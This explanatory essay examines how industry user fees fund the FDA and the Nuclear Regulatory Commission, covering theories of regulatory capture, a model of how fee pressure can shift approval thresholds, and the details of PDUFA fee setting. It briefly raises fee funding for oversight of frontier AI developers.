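# Industry fees that fund hazard regulators, and the risk of regulatory capture

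## Why companies pay for the agencies that regulate them

Congress funds most United States government agencies from general taxes. A smaller group, which includes several regulators of hazardous products, collects much of its budget from the companies it regulates. A drug manufacturer pays the agency that decides whether its drug may go on sale, and the owner of a nuclear power plant pays the agency that inspects the plant. This funding could make a regulator both stronger and friendlier to industry. The agency could hire reviewers it would otherwise have done without, while its managers grow more anxious to keep the companies content.

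### The two agencies

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged it safe and effective. The FDA also oversees vaccines, medical devices, foods, cosmetics and tobacco products. Drug companies have paid for part of the agency's work since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. For fiscal year 2026, fees from all the industries the FDA regulates supply $3.641 billion of its $7.069 billion budget, about 51.5 percent, according to *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026), a fact sheet from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff. Fees cover about 1 percent of the foods program, 73 percent of the human drugs program ($1.813 billion of $2.498 billion) and all of the tobacco program. The human drugs program's budget grew by about $500 million between 2021 and 2026, and fees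 account for all of that growth. Congress's contribution from general funds fell from $689 million to $685 million, before adjusting for inflation.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) works to prevent reactor accidents and the loss or misuse of radioactive material. It licenses the building and running of civilian reactors, sets the conditions, inspects the plants, and enforces its rules. Federal law requires the NRC to collect roughly what it spends from applicants and licensees, except for the cost of certain exempt activities. For fiscal year 2026, that comes to $818.8 million, about 84 percent of its $971.5 million budget, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Less than a quarter of the $818.8 million comes from charges for particular jobs, such as reviewing a company's application. The rest comes from annual fees, which licensees owe for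 holding a license, whether or not they have asked the agency for anything that year.

### Appropriations, taxes, fines and fees

An appropriation is money, or permission to spend it, that a legislature grants an agency, usually for a year. Taxes, fines and fees are ways of raising money, so an agency can collect a lot in fees and still need an appropriation to spend it.

The government imposes a tax through its power to compel payment, and it can spend the proceeds on any public purpose. Saturno (2022) explains in *Congressional Rules and Practices Concerning User Fees and Other Nonrevenue Collections* that the government may charge a fee only to people who use a service or fall under a regulatory program, and that the proceeds must support that service or program. The House of Representatives may treat a fee as a tax if it could raise more than the service costs or if the payers have only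 a weak connection to the service. A tax bill must start in the House and go through the tax-writing committees, whereas a fee bill can start in either chamber and goes to whichever committee handles the subject. The lawmakers who write drug fees are therefore the same ones who handle other drug industry matters.

Unlike a fine, a regulatory fee applies to companies that obey the rules as well as those that break them. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* describes fees as generally voluntary, in contrast to taxes, but adds that a business that refuses to pay may be unable to operate legally. A drug maker or reactor owner must in effect pay or leave the business. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, therefore treats regulatory user fees as a separate category. GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2015) defines them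 as charges on regulated entities in connection with regulation, as distinct from charges such as national park entry fees.

An agency must hand the fees it collects to the Treasury unless a statute provides otherwise. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, charges vehicle and engine manufacturers for certifying that their products meet emission standards. GAO found that Congress had never released that money to the agency for the program and had paid for the work out of ordinary appropriations. By the end of fiscal year 2014, the account held an unused balance of $370 million. The agency therefore did not come to depend on the manufacturers' payments. Capture is a much greater concern where an agency would have to dismiss staff if the fees stopped.

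### The case for fees

The usual argument starts with fairness. A company that wants to sell a drug or run a reactor creates the need for a review and expects to profit if it passes, so the company should pay for the review instead of taxpayers. In a 2008 design guide, GAO calls this the beneficiary-pays principle and says it promotes efficiency as well as equity. Efficiency improves partly because funding can rise with workload. If each fee matches the extra cost of one more application, a surge of applications brings in the money to review them, and the agency need not wait for Congress to respond to the backlog. The Congressional Research Service cautions that such matching is hard when demand is irregular, and that fee income can fall with the economy. It also notes that a proposal to raise a fee may meet less political resistance than a proposal to raise the same sum in taxes.

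Industry often defends the arrangement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, urges Congress to renew the drug fee law before it expires on September 30, 2027, in a letter titled *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). According to the letter, the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug application in 1992, while the median approval time today is 12 months for a standard application and 8 for a priority one. The Chamber attributes the change directly to the fees. Its members include companies that gain from quick approvals, and it compares an average with a median across more than three decades in which much else changed. Still, the fall is large enough that critics of the fees need to explain how the FDA would have achieved it without them.

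The fairness argument for charging companies rests on two principles with different implications. One treats the company as a beneficiary buying a service, so it can reasonably complain about slow delivery. The other holds that the company creates the need for a check and should cover the cost this imposes on others, which gives it no more claim on the outcome than a driver has on the result of a roadworthiness test. The difference matters most when the regulator refuses an application. Refusing a dangerous drug benefits the public but not the applicant, so the beneficiary principle gives no obvious reason to charge the applicant for the refusal. GAO's guide suggests that the share of a program's cost covered by fees should depend on the split between public and private benefit, but nobody can measure that split precisely for drug review or reactor inspection.

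Economists also argue, following the English economist Arthur Pigou, that a charge on an activity that harms bystanders makes those responsible take account of the harm. The Congressional Research Service extends this reasoning to user fees and notes that it can also favor a low fee, since new drugs may bring wide social benefits. Fees at the FDA and the NRC do little to make companies take account of harm, because they follow the agency's costs, and an hour of review costs the same whether a reactor design is safe or dangerous.

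### What counts as capture

Critics of fees often say that the money "captures" the regulator. Used loosely, the word can describe almost any agency that seems too lenient toward its industry. Carpenter and Moss (2014) wanted a definition that evidence could confirm or refute. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, they define regulatory capture as occurring when an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. This can happen in the text of a law or in the way an agency applies it.

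Anyone who alleges capture has to describe the public interest specifically enough that someone could prove the description wrong, and show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's. They also have to show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The two scholars admit that the public interest is hard to define. Carpenter has since suggested in ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, that statutes can serve as the measure, provided the courts have upheld them when challenged. For the FDA, that would mean asking whether the drugs it approves are safe and effective, as the law requires. This test works well for judging an agency's decisions but badly for judging the fee laws themselves, because the FDA negotiates its fees and the attached review-time goals with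 manufacturers before Congress approves them. If industry had turned the law away from the public interest at that stage, a test that uses the law as its standard would miss it.

Carpenter and Moss insist on evidence of industry action because benefit and motive are weak evidence of capture. All regulation redistributes money, so someone always gains. As an example of how scholars go wrong, they cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would adopt the railroads' views as it aged. Writers on regulation have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, though it records only the forecast of a man with a stake in the outcome, not anything the commission did. Carpenter and Moss regard the federal board that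 once controlled entry to the airline business as the closest to a fully demonstrated American case, but even there the evidence of what the airlines did to bring about the policy is insufficient.

A standard of proof this high will miss some real capture, which the two scholars accept in order to curb a more common error. It may miss a lot where fees are involved, because managers who quietly avoid offending the companies that pay their staff leave few documents behind. The drug industry, however, bargains over its FDA fees openly and repeatedly, so its actions there are unusually easy to document. It is harder to establish whether the public lost as a result.

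Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the regulation. Earlier economists, above all George Stigler, worried mainly about established firms using regulation to keep out competitors. For a hazard regulator, the more likely danger is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies make rules or enforcement weaker than lawmakers intended.

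A drug reviewer has to talk to the company whose trial data are under review, and an inspector has to know how a plant's operators think. Over time, this contact can lead officials to see problems as the industry does, but Carpenter and Moss would call this capture only if companies had deliberately encouraged that outlook and it had harmed the public. The appearance of capture can do damage even when there is none. In *User Fees* (2023), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, asks Congress and agencies to consider whether a fee might improperly affect decisions or seem to. Erika Lietzan, the law professor who wrote the study behind that advice, argues in The Regulatory Review's *User Fees Imposed by Federal Agencies* (2024) that a threat to public confidence may be reason enough not to charge a fee.

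Presidential pressure is easy to mistake for industry influence because the two can push in the same direction. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to adopt fixed deadlines for its decisions and caps on its service fees. The NRC put the caps into its 2026 fee rule and left the deadlines for a later one. Applicants will welcome both. But if the agency now works faster, the order is a more direct explanation than the funding it gets from licensees, and the order would count as capture only with proof that the industry had procured it against the public interest. Fee income also doesn't shield an agency from the White House. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds*, a commentary by the law student Danny Finley, notes that the FDA lost nearly 3,500 employees to layoffs under Trump despite its fee income, and that it stops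 collecting fees during a government shutdown.

### Three tests

The dispute over fees comes down to three questions of fact.

An agency's capacity is the staff, skill, tools and time it has for its work. Growing fee income does not prove that capacity has risen, because Congress may cut its own contribution as the fees come in, and the agency may assign all the new staff to one task.

Industry fees may have shifted the FDA's priorities toward reviewing new drugs. According to the National Academies' *Resources for the Drug Safety System*, the number of fee-supported full-time posts in new drug review rose from 600 to 1,320 between 1996 and 2004, while the staff of the office that monitored the dangers of drugs already on sale rose from 52 to 90. Until 2002, the law did not let the FDA spend fee money on safety work after approval. But patients also benefit from getting good drugs sooner,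 so a shift toward speed would be evidence of capture only if safety or effectiveness suffered.

**Did the fees cause the move?** The National Academies committee acknowledged that drug companies have great influence in Washington whether or not they fund the FDA. Patients and members of Congress have also had their own reasons to want faster reviews. Isolating the effect of the fees would require comparing the FDA with the same agency on the same budget from general taxation, which nobody can observe directly. Any harm might also come from the terms attached to the fees rather than from the money itself. The committee did not object in principle to performance goals, and was troubled most by the "strings" that limited how the FDA could spend the fees. If those restrictions cause the harm, Congress could remove them and keep the income.

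An agency can fail the second and third tests without being captured. Suppose a deadline attached to a fee leads reviewers to neglect some other duty, and no company wanted or foresaw this. The fee has distorted the agency's work, and the public may be worse off, but this isn't capture, because capture requires intent by the industry. The remedy would be to redesign the fee rather than police the companies' conduct.

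These questions now matter for artificial intelligence because, under New York's law and several proposals in Congress, frontier developers, the companies that train AI models above a legal threshold of computing power, may have to pay toward their own oversight. Fees are attractive because an AI regulator would need scarce and expensive specialists whom the same companies want to hire. But the FDA and the NRC collect fees from many companies, while only a handful train the most powerful AI models, so losing any one of them could badly hurt a new agency's budget.

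## How fee money could strengthen or bias a regulator

The best-known theory of why regulation favors industry concerns elections rather than agency budgets. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. One example was the quota on imported oil, which by Stigler's figures cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 a person. Stigler thought informed voters would have rejected the quota in a referendum, but voters instead choose representatives who settle hundreds of questions at once. Someone who loses $25 on one of those questions has little reason to study it, unlike an oil refiner with millions at stake. A politician who denies favors to ten large industries can expect all ten to back a successor more willing to grant them.

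Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railroads most on short hauls, and the limits were tighter, as he expected, where the average rail haul was short. Length of haul, the number of trucks on farms and road quality together accounted for about half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

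Later writers accept the article's point about unequal stakes more readily than its sweeping conclusion. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that the economist Sam Peltzman also prefers a less absolute version and points out that rules that improve health can still favor big companies. A large drug maker can afford to prove a drug safe and effective far more easily than a small innovator can.

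Stigler's logic suggests looking for industry influence in the fee law itself. The companies that will pay the fee have a strong incentive to follow the bill closely, while a patient who may one day take a badly reviewed drug has almost none. A large flat fee could also benefit established companies by keeping small ones out. Stigler saw no point in preaching to regulators and proposed instead to change the commission's political support and "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers." A fee that companies help to negotiate moves toward tying the regulator's rewards to its services to industry.

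### A regulator that hides what it knows

Stigler paid little attention to what happens inside an agency. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, placed the agency between a regulated firm and Congress and asked when it would hide information about the firm from Congress. In the model, which their 1988 working paper sets out in full, the firm's costs are either low or high, and only the firm is sure which. The agency discovers the truth with some probability and otherwise learns nothing. It can suppress evidence but can't forge it. When Congress doesn't know the firm's costs, a low-cost firm can pass itself off as a high-cost one and collect extra profit, so it will offer the agency favors to hide the evidence.

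Favors are a wasteful way to pay someone. A bribe risks prosecution, and a dinner is worth less to an official than the money it cost. Laffont and Tirole therefore assume that the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency something it values at one dollar. Congress can keep the agency honest by rewarding it for reporting what it finds, provided that

reward ≥ (firm's gain from silence) / (1 + λ).

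Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agency's silence is worth $12 million to the firm, and that the firm must spend $4 to give the agency $1 of benefit. The firm could then give the agency up to $3 million of benefit, so the reward must be at least that much. If the firm finds a way to provide each $1 of benefit for $2, the necessary reward doubles to $6 million. Because rewards are expensive, Congress also tries to reduce what the firm gains from silence by reimbursing more of the firm's actual costs. This leaves the firm with less profit to protect but weakens its incentive to cut costs.

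The model doesn't include fees, but they could enter it in two places. Laffont and Tirole suggest that the agency's investigation budget might determine its chance of discovering the truth. Fees that enlarge the budget would raise that chance, which would benefit the public. Fees could also lower λ, because a company can legally please or punish an agency by supporting or opposing its next fee bill, and this would harm the public. The model allows both effects to occur at once.

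In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency's only power is to withhold information, so it can help groups that want Congress kept ignorant but not groups that want the truth disclosed. A company that wanted a warning sign hidden could therefore use this kind of influence, while patients who would want to hear the warning could not. However, Laffont and Tirole were modeling the costs of a monopoly, and drug safety is only an analogy. A drug's dangers may come to light after it goes on sale whatever the agency reported, which gives the agency its own reason not to hide them.

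### A regulator with a reputation to protect

The publisher's summary of *Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2010) describes the FDA's reputation as the main source of the agency's power and also one of the limits on it. The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad, helped it win wider powers from Congress in 1962. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) that the public trusts the agency because people believe it has kept them safe and generally "gets it right."

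Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, turned this into a model of when such an agency would approve a drug. The agency revises its estimate of the drug's danger after each trial result. Approval brings a political payoff, which is larger when many patients have the disease, when they and their allies press hard for approval, and when few other treatments exist. Approving a dangerous drug damages the agency's reputation, and a later recall does not repair the damage. With unlimited evidence, the agency would approve any drug whose danger μ was below δA, where A is the payoff and δ is the rate at which the agency discounts the future. With limited evidence, it requires a lower estimate because later results may show the drug is more dangerous. This threshold rises toward δA as the agency has less left to learn.

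Large companies get faster approvals in this model even though the agency has no wish to favor them. When a company submits many drugs, the agency becomes familiar with it and less uncertain about its products, so the agency has less reason to wait. Up to a point, a familiar company with a below-average safety record can even get approval faster than an unknown one. Stigler advised inferring a regulation's purpose from who benefits, but here that method would mistake the effect of familiarity for capture.

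If Carpenter is right, industry money should have the least effect where a mistake would be public and easy to trace to the agency. It should have more effect on work that outsiders seldom notice, such as checking whether companies finish the safety studies they have promised. But fees might also change what the agency's reputation depends on, because once it publishes its record against a deadline, being late becomes a visible failure too. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, praised its historical scholarship but found it less useful for explaining why regulators act as they do.

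### Five routes

Applied to fees, these theories suggest several ways in which the money could change a regulator's behavior, and each should leave different traces.

Some fee laws expire unless Congress renews them. The agency's managers and the companies both know that a failed renewal would mean layoffs at the agency, so even without a threat, managers may avoid quarrels with the industry in the year when the renewal bill is before Congress. If they do, the agency's concessions should cluster shortly before renewal, and they should concern things the whole industry wants, because no single company decides whether the law continues.

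Conditions attached to fee money can bias even an agency that has no fear of losing it. A deadline gives reviewers a reason to finish on time, and a ban on using fees for a task means that only money from Congress can fund it. If a deadline is the source of bias, decisions should bunch just before it, and reviewers should make more mistakes in rushed decisions. These effects should not depend on a company's size or its friendliness with the agency.

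A payer may also leave. It can go out of business, stop applying or, like some banks, move to another supervisor. An agency with 50 equal payers loses 2 percent of its fee income when one leaves, whereas an agency with four loses a quarter. A law that makes the remaining companies cover the gap protects the budget but annoys those companies. If the risk of losing payers biases a regulator, it should favor large payers that could plausibly leave. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly wealthy member governments, surveyed energy, water, transport and other economic regulators in 2021. According to the OECD's *Equipping Agile and Autonomous Regulators*, fee-funded regulators named the economic condition of the industry they oversee as the main threat to their funding.

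Work that earns fees can crowd out work that doesn't. An agency that must meet deadlines on paid applications, and gets no extra money for following up complaints, will be tempted to move staff from complaints to applications. Its handling of complaints would then suffer, even if its paid reviews were excellent. The risk should be greatest where a fee pays for one specific job, which the OECD found at only 19 percent of fee-funded regulators. Most collect a periodic charge based on a company's revenue or activity, which the agency can more easily spread across its duties.

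Hourly billing can bias a regulator against the companies that pay its fees. If an agency earns more from a slow review than from a quick one, its staff have a reason to ask another round of questions. The signs would be long reviews, large bills and complaints from companies. This incentive weakens if the law fixes the agency's total income for the year, because the extra hours billed to one applicant then reduce what other companies owe. The agency could still work more slowly if a heavy workload helps it justify a bigger budget next time.

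### Why speed cannot settle the question

A small model of a single decision shows how hard it is to tell these effects apart. A reviewer thinks a drug has a probability p of causing serious harm. If the reviewer approves it and it proves harmful, the cost is H. If the reviewer holds it back and it was safe all along, patients and the company have waited for nothing, at cost D. The expected cost of approving is pH and the expected cost of holding back is (1 − p)D. Approval is the better choice when pH < (1 − p)D, which rearranges to

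p < D / (D + H).

With D = 1 and H = 9, the cut-off is 0.10, so the reviewer approves drugs with less than a one-in-ten chance of serious harm. If a renewal fight or a new deadline makes delay feel twice as bad, D becomes 2 and the cut-off rises to 2/11, or about 0.18. The reviewer then accepts more risk without having learned anything new about any drug.

More staff would make the estimate of p more accurate without changing the cut-off. Suppose a first review gives each of 100 drugs a 15 percent chance of causing serious harm. Fifteen of them are in fact harmful, but the reviewer can't tell which. At a cut-off of 0.10, the reviewer holds back all 100. If pressure raises the cut-off to 0.18, the reviewer approves all 100. Suppose instead that the cut-off stays at 0.10 and the agency has enough statisticians to run a further check straight away, which flags 12 of the 15 harmful drugs and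 wrongly flags 5 of the 85 safe ones. Only 3 of the 83 drugs it clears are harmful, a risk of under 4 percent, so the reviewer approves all 83 and holds back the other 17.

| | Approved at once | Harmful drugs approved | Safe drugs held back | Total cost (D = 1, H = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agency | 0 | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| Delay weighs twice as much | 100 | 15 | 0 | 135 |
| Better estimates | 83 | 3 | 5 | 32 |

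The average review gets shorter in both altered cases, but the total cost rises by more than half in one and falls by more than half in the other. Anyone who looked only at approval times would see the same improvement in both. In Carpenter's fuller model, approvals likewise come sooner if the political payoff rises or if the agency is less uncertain. The agency in that model is less uncertain because it knows a company well, so extending the result to extra staff is an inference, though a natural one. Extra reviewers can also shorten the queue without changing the estimates or the cut-off.

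A slower review is just as ambiguous. Better analysis will sometimes find a problem with a drug that the old agency would have approved, and the review then takes longer. But if hourly billing led the reviewer to give delay half as much weight as before, the cut-off would drop to about 0.05, and reviews would lengthen for a reason that has little to do with safety.

Counting how many approved drugs later prove harmful is a better measure, but it can miss a real change. An agency might approve 1,000 drugs, of which 30 turn out to be harmful, then loosen its cut-off and approve 50 more, of which 7 are harmful. The new drugs are almost five times as risky as the old ones, yet the overall rate rises only from 3.0 to 3.5 percent, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Researchers have a better chance of finding the effect if they can pick out the decisions that the fee was most likely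 to change, such as those made just before a deadline.

Proof that the cut-off had risen would not show that the public was worse off. The original weights were the agency's own, and an agency that fears for its reputation may give delay too little weight, because patients harmed by waiting for a good drug are harder to identify than those injured by a bad one. If the public's true weights were D = 2 and H = 9, holding back all 100 drugs would cause a loss of 170 and approving them all a loss of 135, so pressure to hurry would have reduced the loss. Better estimates would reduce it much further, to 37. Extra capacity is the safer benefit to hope for from fees, because it helps under either set of weights.

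### Tax funding as the alternative

Defenders of fees can reply that industry also lobbies the people who control taxpayers' money. Stigler's theory supports this reply. In it, the industry goes to the political parties, which need votes and resources, and an agency that depends wholly on the legislature depends on those same parties. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress serves the public, but they call this an oversimplification. They list several ways to influence an agency that don't require fees, including future jobs for its staff and campaign money for the elected officials who oversee it.

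The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) similarly argues that the source of a regulator's money matters less than how governments decide the amount and how freely the regulator can spend it. A government or parliament that dislikes a decision can cut a tax-funded regulator's budget, and annual budgets make this easier than multi-year ones. The OECD's 2021 survey found that 90 percent of regulators had annual budgets. Companies can also press ministers and members of parliament to act against a regulator. The 2016 report's summary of the academic literature lists an independent regulator with its own financing as a possible remedy for capture.

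The OECD's non-binding Best Practice Principles for the Governance of Regulators (2014) cover funding as one of seven subjects, and their advice on fees is mostly about who sets them. A regulator should not set its own cost-recovery fees without arm's-length oversight, and the fees should cover only its costs and ideally stay in place for several years. In a 2021 survey, 43 percent of fee-funded regulators set their own fee levels, and another 45 percent proposed them to a parliament, a ministry or another government body. The OECD's guidance grew largely out of experience with regulators of prices and competition, whose mistakes usually lead to high bills, so it is less helpful for agencies whose mistakes can kill people.

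Tax funding is not a neutral baseline. An agency that gave up its fees would exchange one kind of dependence for another, and might lose staff in the process. But fees do not end the dependence on Congress, because the FDA and the NRC still need appropriations to spend them. An unhappy company can therefore seek influence through the appropriations committees as well as the fee negotiations. Combining fees and taxes may not make a budget secure either. In the OECD's survey, 41 percent of regulators with mixed funding said they had lacked sufficient money over the previous five years, a considerably higher share than among those funded by fees or taxes alone, though the OECD cautions that the mix may not be the cause.

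## How drug user fees work at the FDA

The FDA has funded drug review with both industry fees and appropriations since 1992. In the late 1980s, the median approval time for a new drug application was 29 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2013). Patient advocates, notably AIDS activists, argued that people were dying while drugs waited for a decision. Manufacturers wanted to start recovering their research costs sooner, and the FDA estimated that each month of delay cost a company an average of $10 million.

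The agency said it had too few scientists to clear the backlog and too little money from Congress to hire more. For over 20 years it had sought permission to charge fees, but drug companies generally opposed the idea. They feared that the Treasury would keep the money to reduce the federal debt, much as vehicle makers' certification fees have sat unused in a government account. David Kessler, then the FDA commissioner, won the companies over by promising that the FDA would accept target times for its reviews and that the fees would add to the money from Congress instead of replacing it. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA).

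### A decision by a date

The FDA negotiates the target times with the industry, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services sends them to Congress in a letter. The statute refers to this letter but does not contain the times. Since 2007 it has also required the letter and prescribed how the FDA must consult the public about it.

For fiscal years 2023 to 2027, the FDA's main performance goals concern drugs that contain a new molecule. The agency has committed to acting on 90 percent of standard applications within 10 months of the filing date, and on 90 percent of priority applications within 6 months. The filing date falls 60 days after the application arrives, which gives the agency time to check that it is complete enough to review. A drug gets priority if the FDA expects it to offer significant benefits over drugs already on the market, according to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration*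 (2002). Counting from arrival, a company can usually expect an answer within about 12 months for a standard drug and 8 for a priority one.

The FDA acts on an application by either approving the drug or sending the company a letter explaining why it can't do so yet. A rejection on the last permitted day meets the goal just as an approval would. At a 2002 U.S. House hearing, one speaker stressed that paying the fee "in no way guarantees approval of a product."

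A company pays the application fee when it submits a drug for approval, and it gets no refund if the FDA rejects the drug. It can normally resubmit the application without paying again. The FDA therefore doesn't lose the fee by rejecting a drug, though it may later have to review the same drug again for no extra money.

If the FDA decides late on an application, the company has no claim against it. The drug is not approved by default, and the FDA does not refund fees for lateness. Each goal covers a whole year's applications, so one in ten can run late without the agency missing the goal. If the FDA misses a goal, the main consequence is embarrassment. It has to report its results to Congress every year, most recently in the *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*, and companies can bring up a poor record when they negotiate the next set of terms. By its own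 count, the agency met or exceeded 10 of its 12 goals for applications submitted in fiscal year 2010.

### Who pays, and how much

Companies pay an application fee and a program fee. The application fee for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, is $4,600,753 if approval requires clinical data on safety or effectiveness, and $2,300,376 if it doesn't. The program fee is $416,857 a year for each prescription product a company already has on the market. According to the FDA's guide for payers, *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, but a company owes no more than five program fees for the products in a single approved application.

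Many drug applications are exempt from fees or qualify for a waiver. A drug for a rare disease normally owes no application fee, and a small business can get a waiver for its first application. The FDA can also waive fees to protect public health or when a fee would significantly hinder innovation. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, applicants paid fees for the equivalent of 68 full applications that year but not for another 51. Companies paid the program fee for 2,781 approved products but not for another 2,758, mostly because of exceptions such as the one for products with a pharmaceutical equivalent on the market.

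Suppose a company submits one new drug with clinical data in fiscal year 2027 and sells five other products, none of them exempt.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Application fee | $4,600,753 |
| Five program fees of $416,857 | $2,084,285 |
| Total | $6,685,038 |

If the new drug treated only a rare disease, the company would owe only the $2,084,285 in program fees. If the FDA found the application too incomplete to file, it would refund 75 percent of the application fee, or about $3.45 million. If the FDA approved the drug in two strengths, the company would have seven products and owe $2,917,999 a year in program fees at 2027 rates.

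The application fee was $256,846 in 1998, according to the Cato Institute's *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*. It is now about 18 times as high, while consumer prices have roughly doubled. The fee still equals the cost of only about two weeks of delay by the FDA's 1992 estimate, even without adjusting that estimate for inflation. A company that expects the fees to bring a decision one month sooner therefore has good reason to pay them, and to care more about the deadlines than the price.

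### How the FDA sets the fees

The FDA calculates how much money the whole drug user fee program should raise and divides that sum among the payers, rather than billing each company for the hours FDA reviewers spend. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives each step of the calculation for that year.

The FDA started with a base of $1,434.4 million, carried forward from the year before. It added $72.2 million for inflation, at a rate of 5.03 percent, which is a weighted average of the growth in its staff costs and in Washington-area consumer prices. It also added three sums that follow from the 2022 renewal of the law: $4.0 million for recruiting and keeping scientists, $4.9 million for new posts, and $40.6 million for other costs of the improvements it had promised.

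Two other adjustments were zero in 2026 but can change the total in other years. The FDA can raise the total if it forecasts more applications, meetings and other submissions than its staff could handle. It must also raise the total if its reserve of unspent fees would otherwise fall below 10 weeks of operating costs, and lower it if the reserve would exceed 14 weeks.

The target came to $1,556,038,000. By law, application fees must supply 20 percent of the target and program fees 80 percent. The FDA assumed 66.469 paying applications, the average for the previous ten years, and 2,815 paying products:

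application fee = 0.20 × $1,556,038,000 / 66.469 = $4,682,003

program fee = 0.80 × $1,556,038,000 / 2,815 = $442,213

Because the total revenue target is set before the individual fees, the FDA has little to gain financially from approving one more drug. An extra product brings in another fee, but it also lowers the fee that everyone pays the next year. A single company has little leverage either. A company with 100 products subject to the fee would have owed about $44 million in program fees in 2026, less than 3 percent of the target. If it had left, the other companies would have made up most of the loss the following year. The FDA pools the money and states in its financial report that the charges "are not a fee for service." If the fees bias the agency, the terms that the industry negotiates as a group are a more likely cause than any one company's payments.

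Fee income is steadier because a large share of it comes from program fees. Until 2017 the law split the revenue equally among applications, products and factories. From 1998 to 2002, the FDA also had to set the product and factory fees to raise as much as it expected from applications, so a fall in paying applications reduced revenue from all three. According to the FDA's *FY 2002 PDUFA Financial Report* (2003), such a fall in 2001 cut the next year's expected income by about $22 million. The FDA's workload had not declined, because more of the submissions were of kinds that required no fee. The agency had to hold back other spending to be sure it could pay its existing reviewers. Under the present formula, application fees came in 25 percent below the estimate for 2024, yet total fee income missed its target by only about 0.1 percent.

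The FDA has recently had trouble spending its fees. It carried $414 million in fees out of fiscal year 2025, up from $297 million a year earlier. The 2022 renewal paid for 352 new posts over five years, but the agency filled only 24 in 2025, against a planned 82, according to its *Five-Year Financial Plan*. The FDA says it has often underspent because hiring is difficult and because it can't be sure when money will arrive. In the plan, it expected the reserve it keeps against a bad year to exceed the 14-week ceiling by the end of 2026, which would force it to cut fees for 2027. Fees did fall, by 1.7 percent for applications and 5.7 percent for products, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

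### Public money as a condition

Kessler's promise that fees would not replace public money became a pair of spending triggers, which apply every year. Congress must give the FDA as a whole at least as much as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. The agency must also spend at least as much of its appropriations on drug review as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation. For fiscal year 2025, the minimum for drug review was

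$147,959,689 × (307.671 / 158.3) = $287.6 million,

where the fraction is the consumer price index for October 2023 over the index for October 1996. The FDA spent $399.0 million. The margin was even wider for the agency's total appropriation, which was $3.52 billion against a minimum of $1.59 billion.

If the FDA's total appropriation fell below the required minimum, the agency would have to refund the year's fees, which would be far more serious than missing a review deadline. Drug companies therefore have a reason to lobby for the FDA's public funding as well as its fees.

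The triggers have stopped Congress from replacing its own money with the industry's, but they have not kept the two in proportion. The minimum rises with consumer prices and is not adjusted for how many drugs the FDA must review or how complex they are. After adjusting for inflation, the FDA's spending on drug review from appropriations grew by about 39 percent between 1997 and 2025, while its spending from fees grew more than eightfold. Fees paid for roughly nine-tenths of the total increase.

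The rule can also hurt the FDA's other work. The agency warns in its financial plan that it may have to cut activities other than drug review to meet the minimum when Congress does not cover inflation and mandatory pay rises. Food safety is especially exposed because it depends almost entirely on appropriations. A rule meant to protect the public's contribution to drug review can therefore shift the FDA's priorities toward the work that companies pay for, even if nobody intended it.

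Congress must also approve the fees in each year's appropriations act. The FDA still holds $78.9 million that it collected above the approved amounts in seven years before 2010, and it doesn't know whether it will ever be able to spend the money. Congress has since reworded the acts to release any excess automatically. Late acts remain a problem. The act for fiscal year 2003 became law almost five months into the year, and the FDA could not begin its planned extra hiring until then. Program fees are now due on October 1 or just after the appropriations act becomes law, whichever is later, so a late act also delays the companies' payments.

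### What the fees may pay for

The 1992 law limited fee spending to the period between a company's application and the FDA's decision. Fees could pay for reviewing the data, writing to applicants about shortcomings, and inspecting factories before approval, but not for collecting and analyzing reports of side effects once a drug was on sale. However, the terms in force until 2002 did allow the FDA to use fees to review post-approval studies that a company had agreed to carry out as a condition of approval.

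Congress has widened the permitted uses of the fees over time. The 1997 renewal extended them to the clinical trials that come before an application. At the same time, the FDA agreed to phase out fee-funded research, although the law allowed it.

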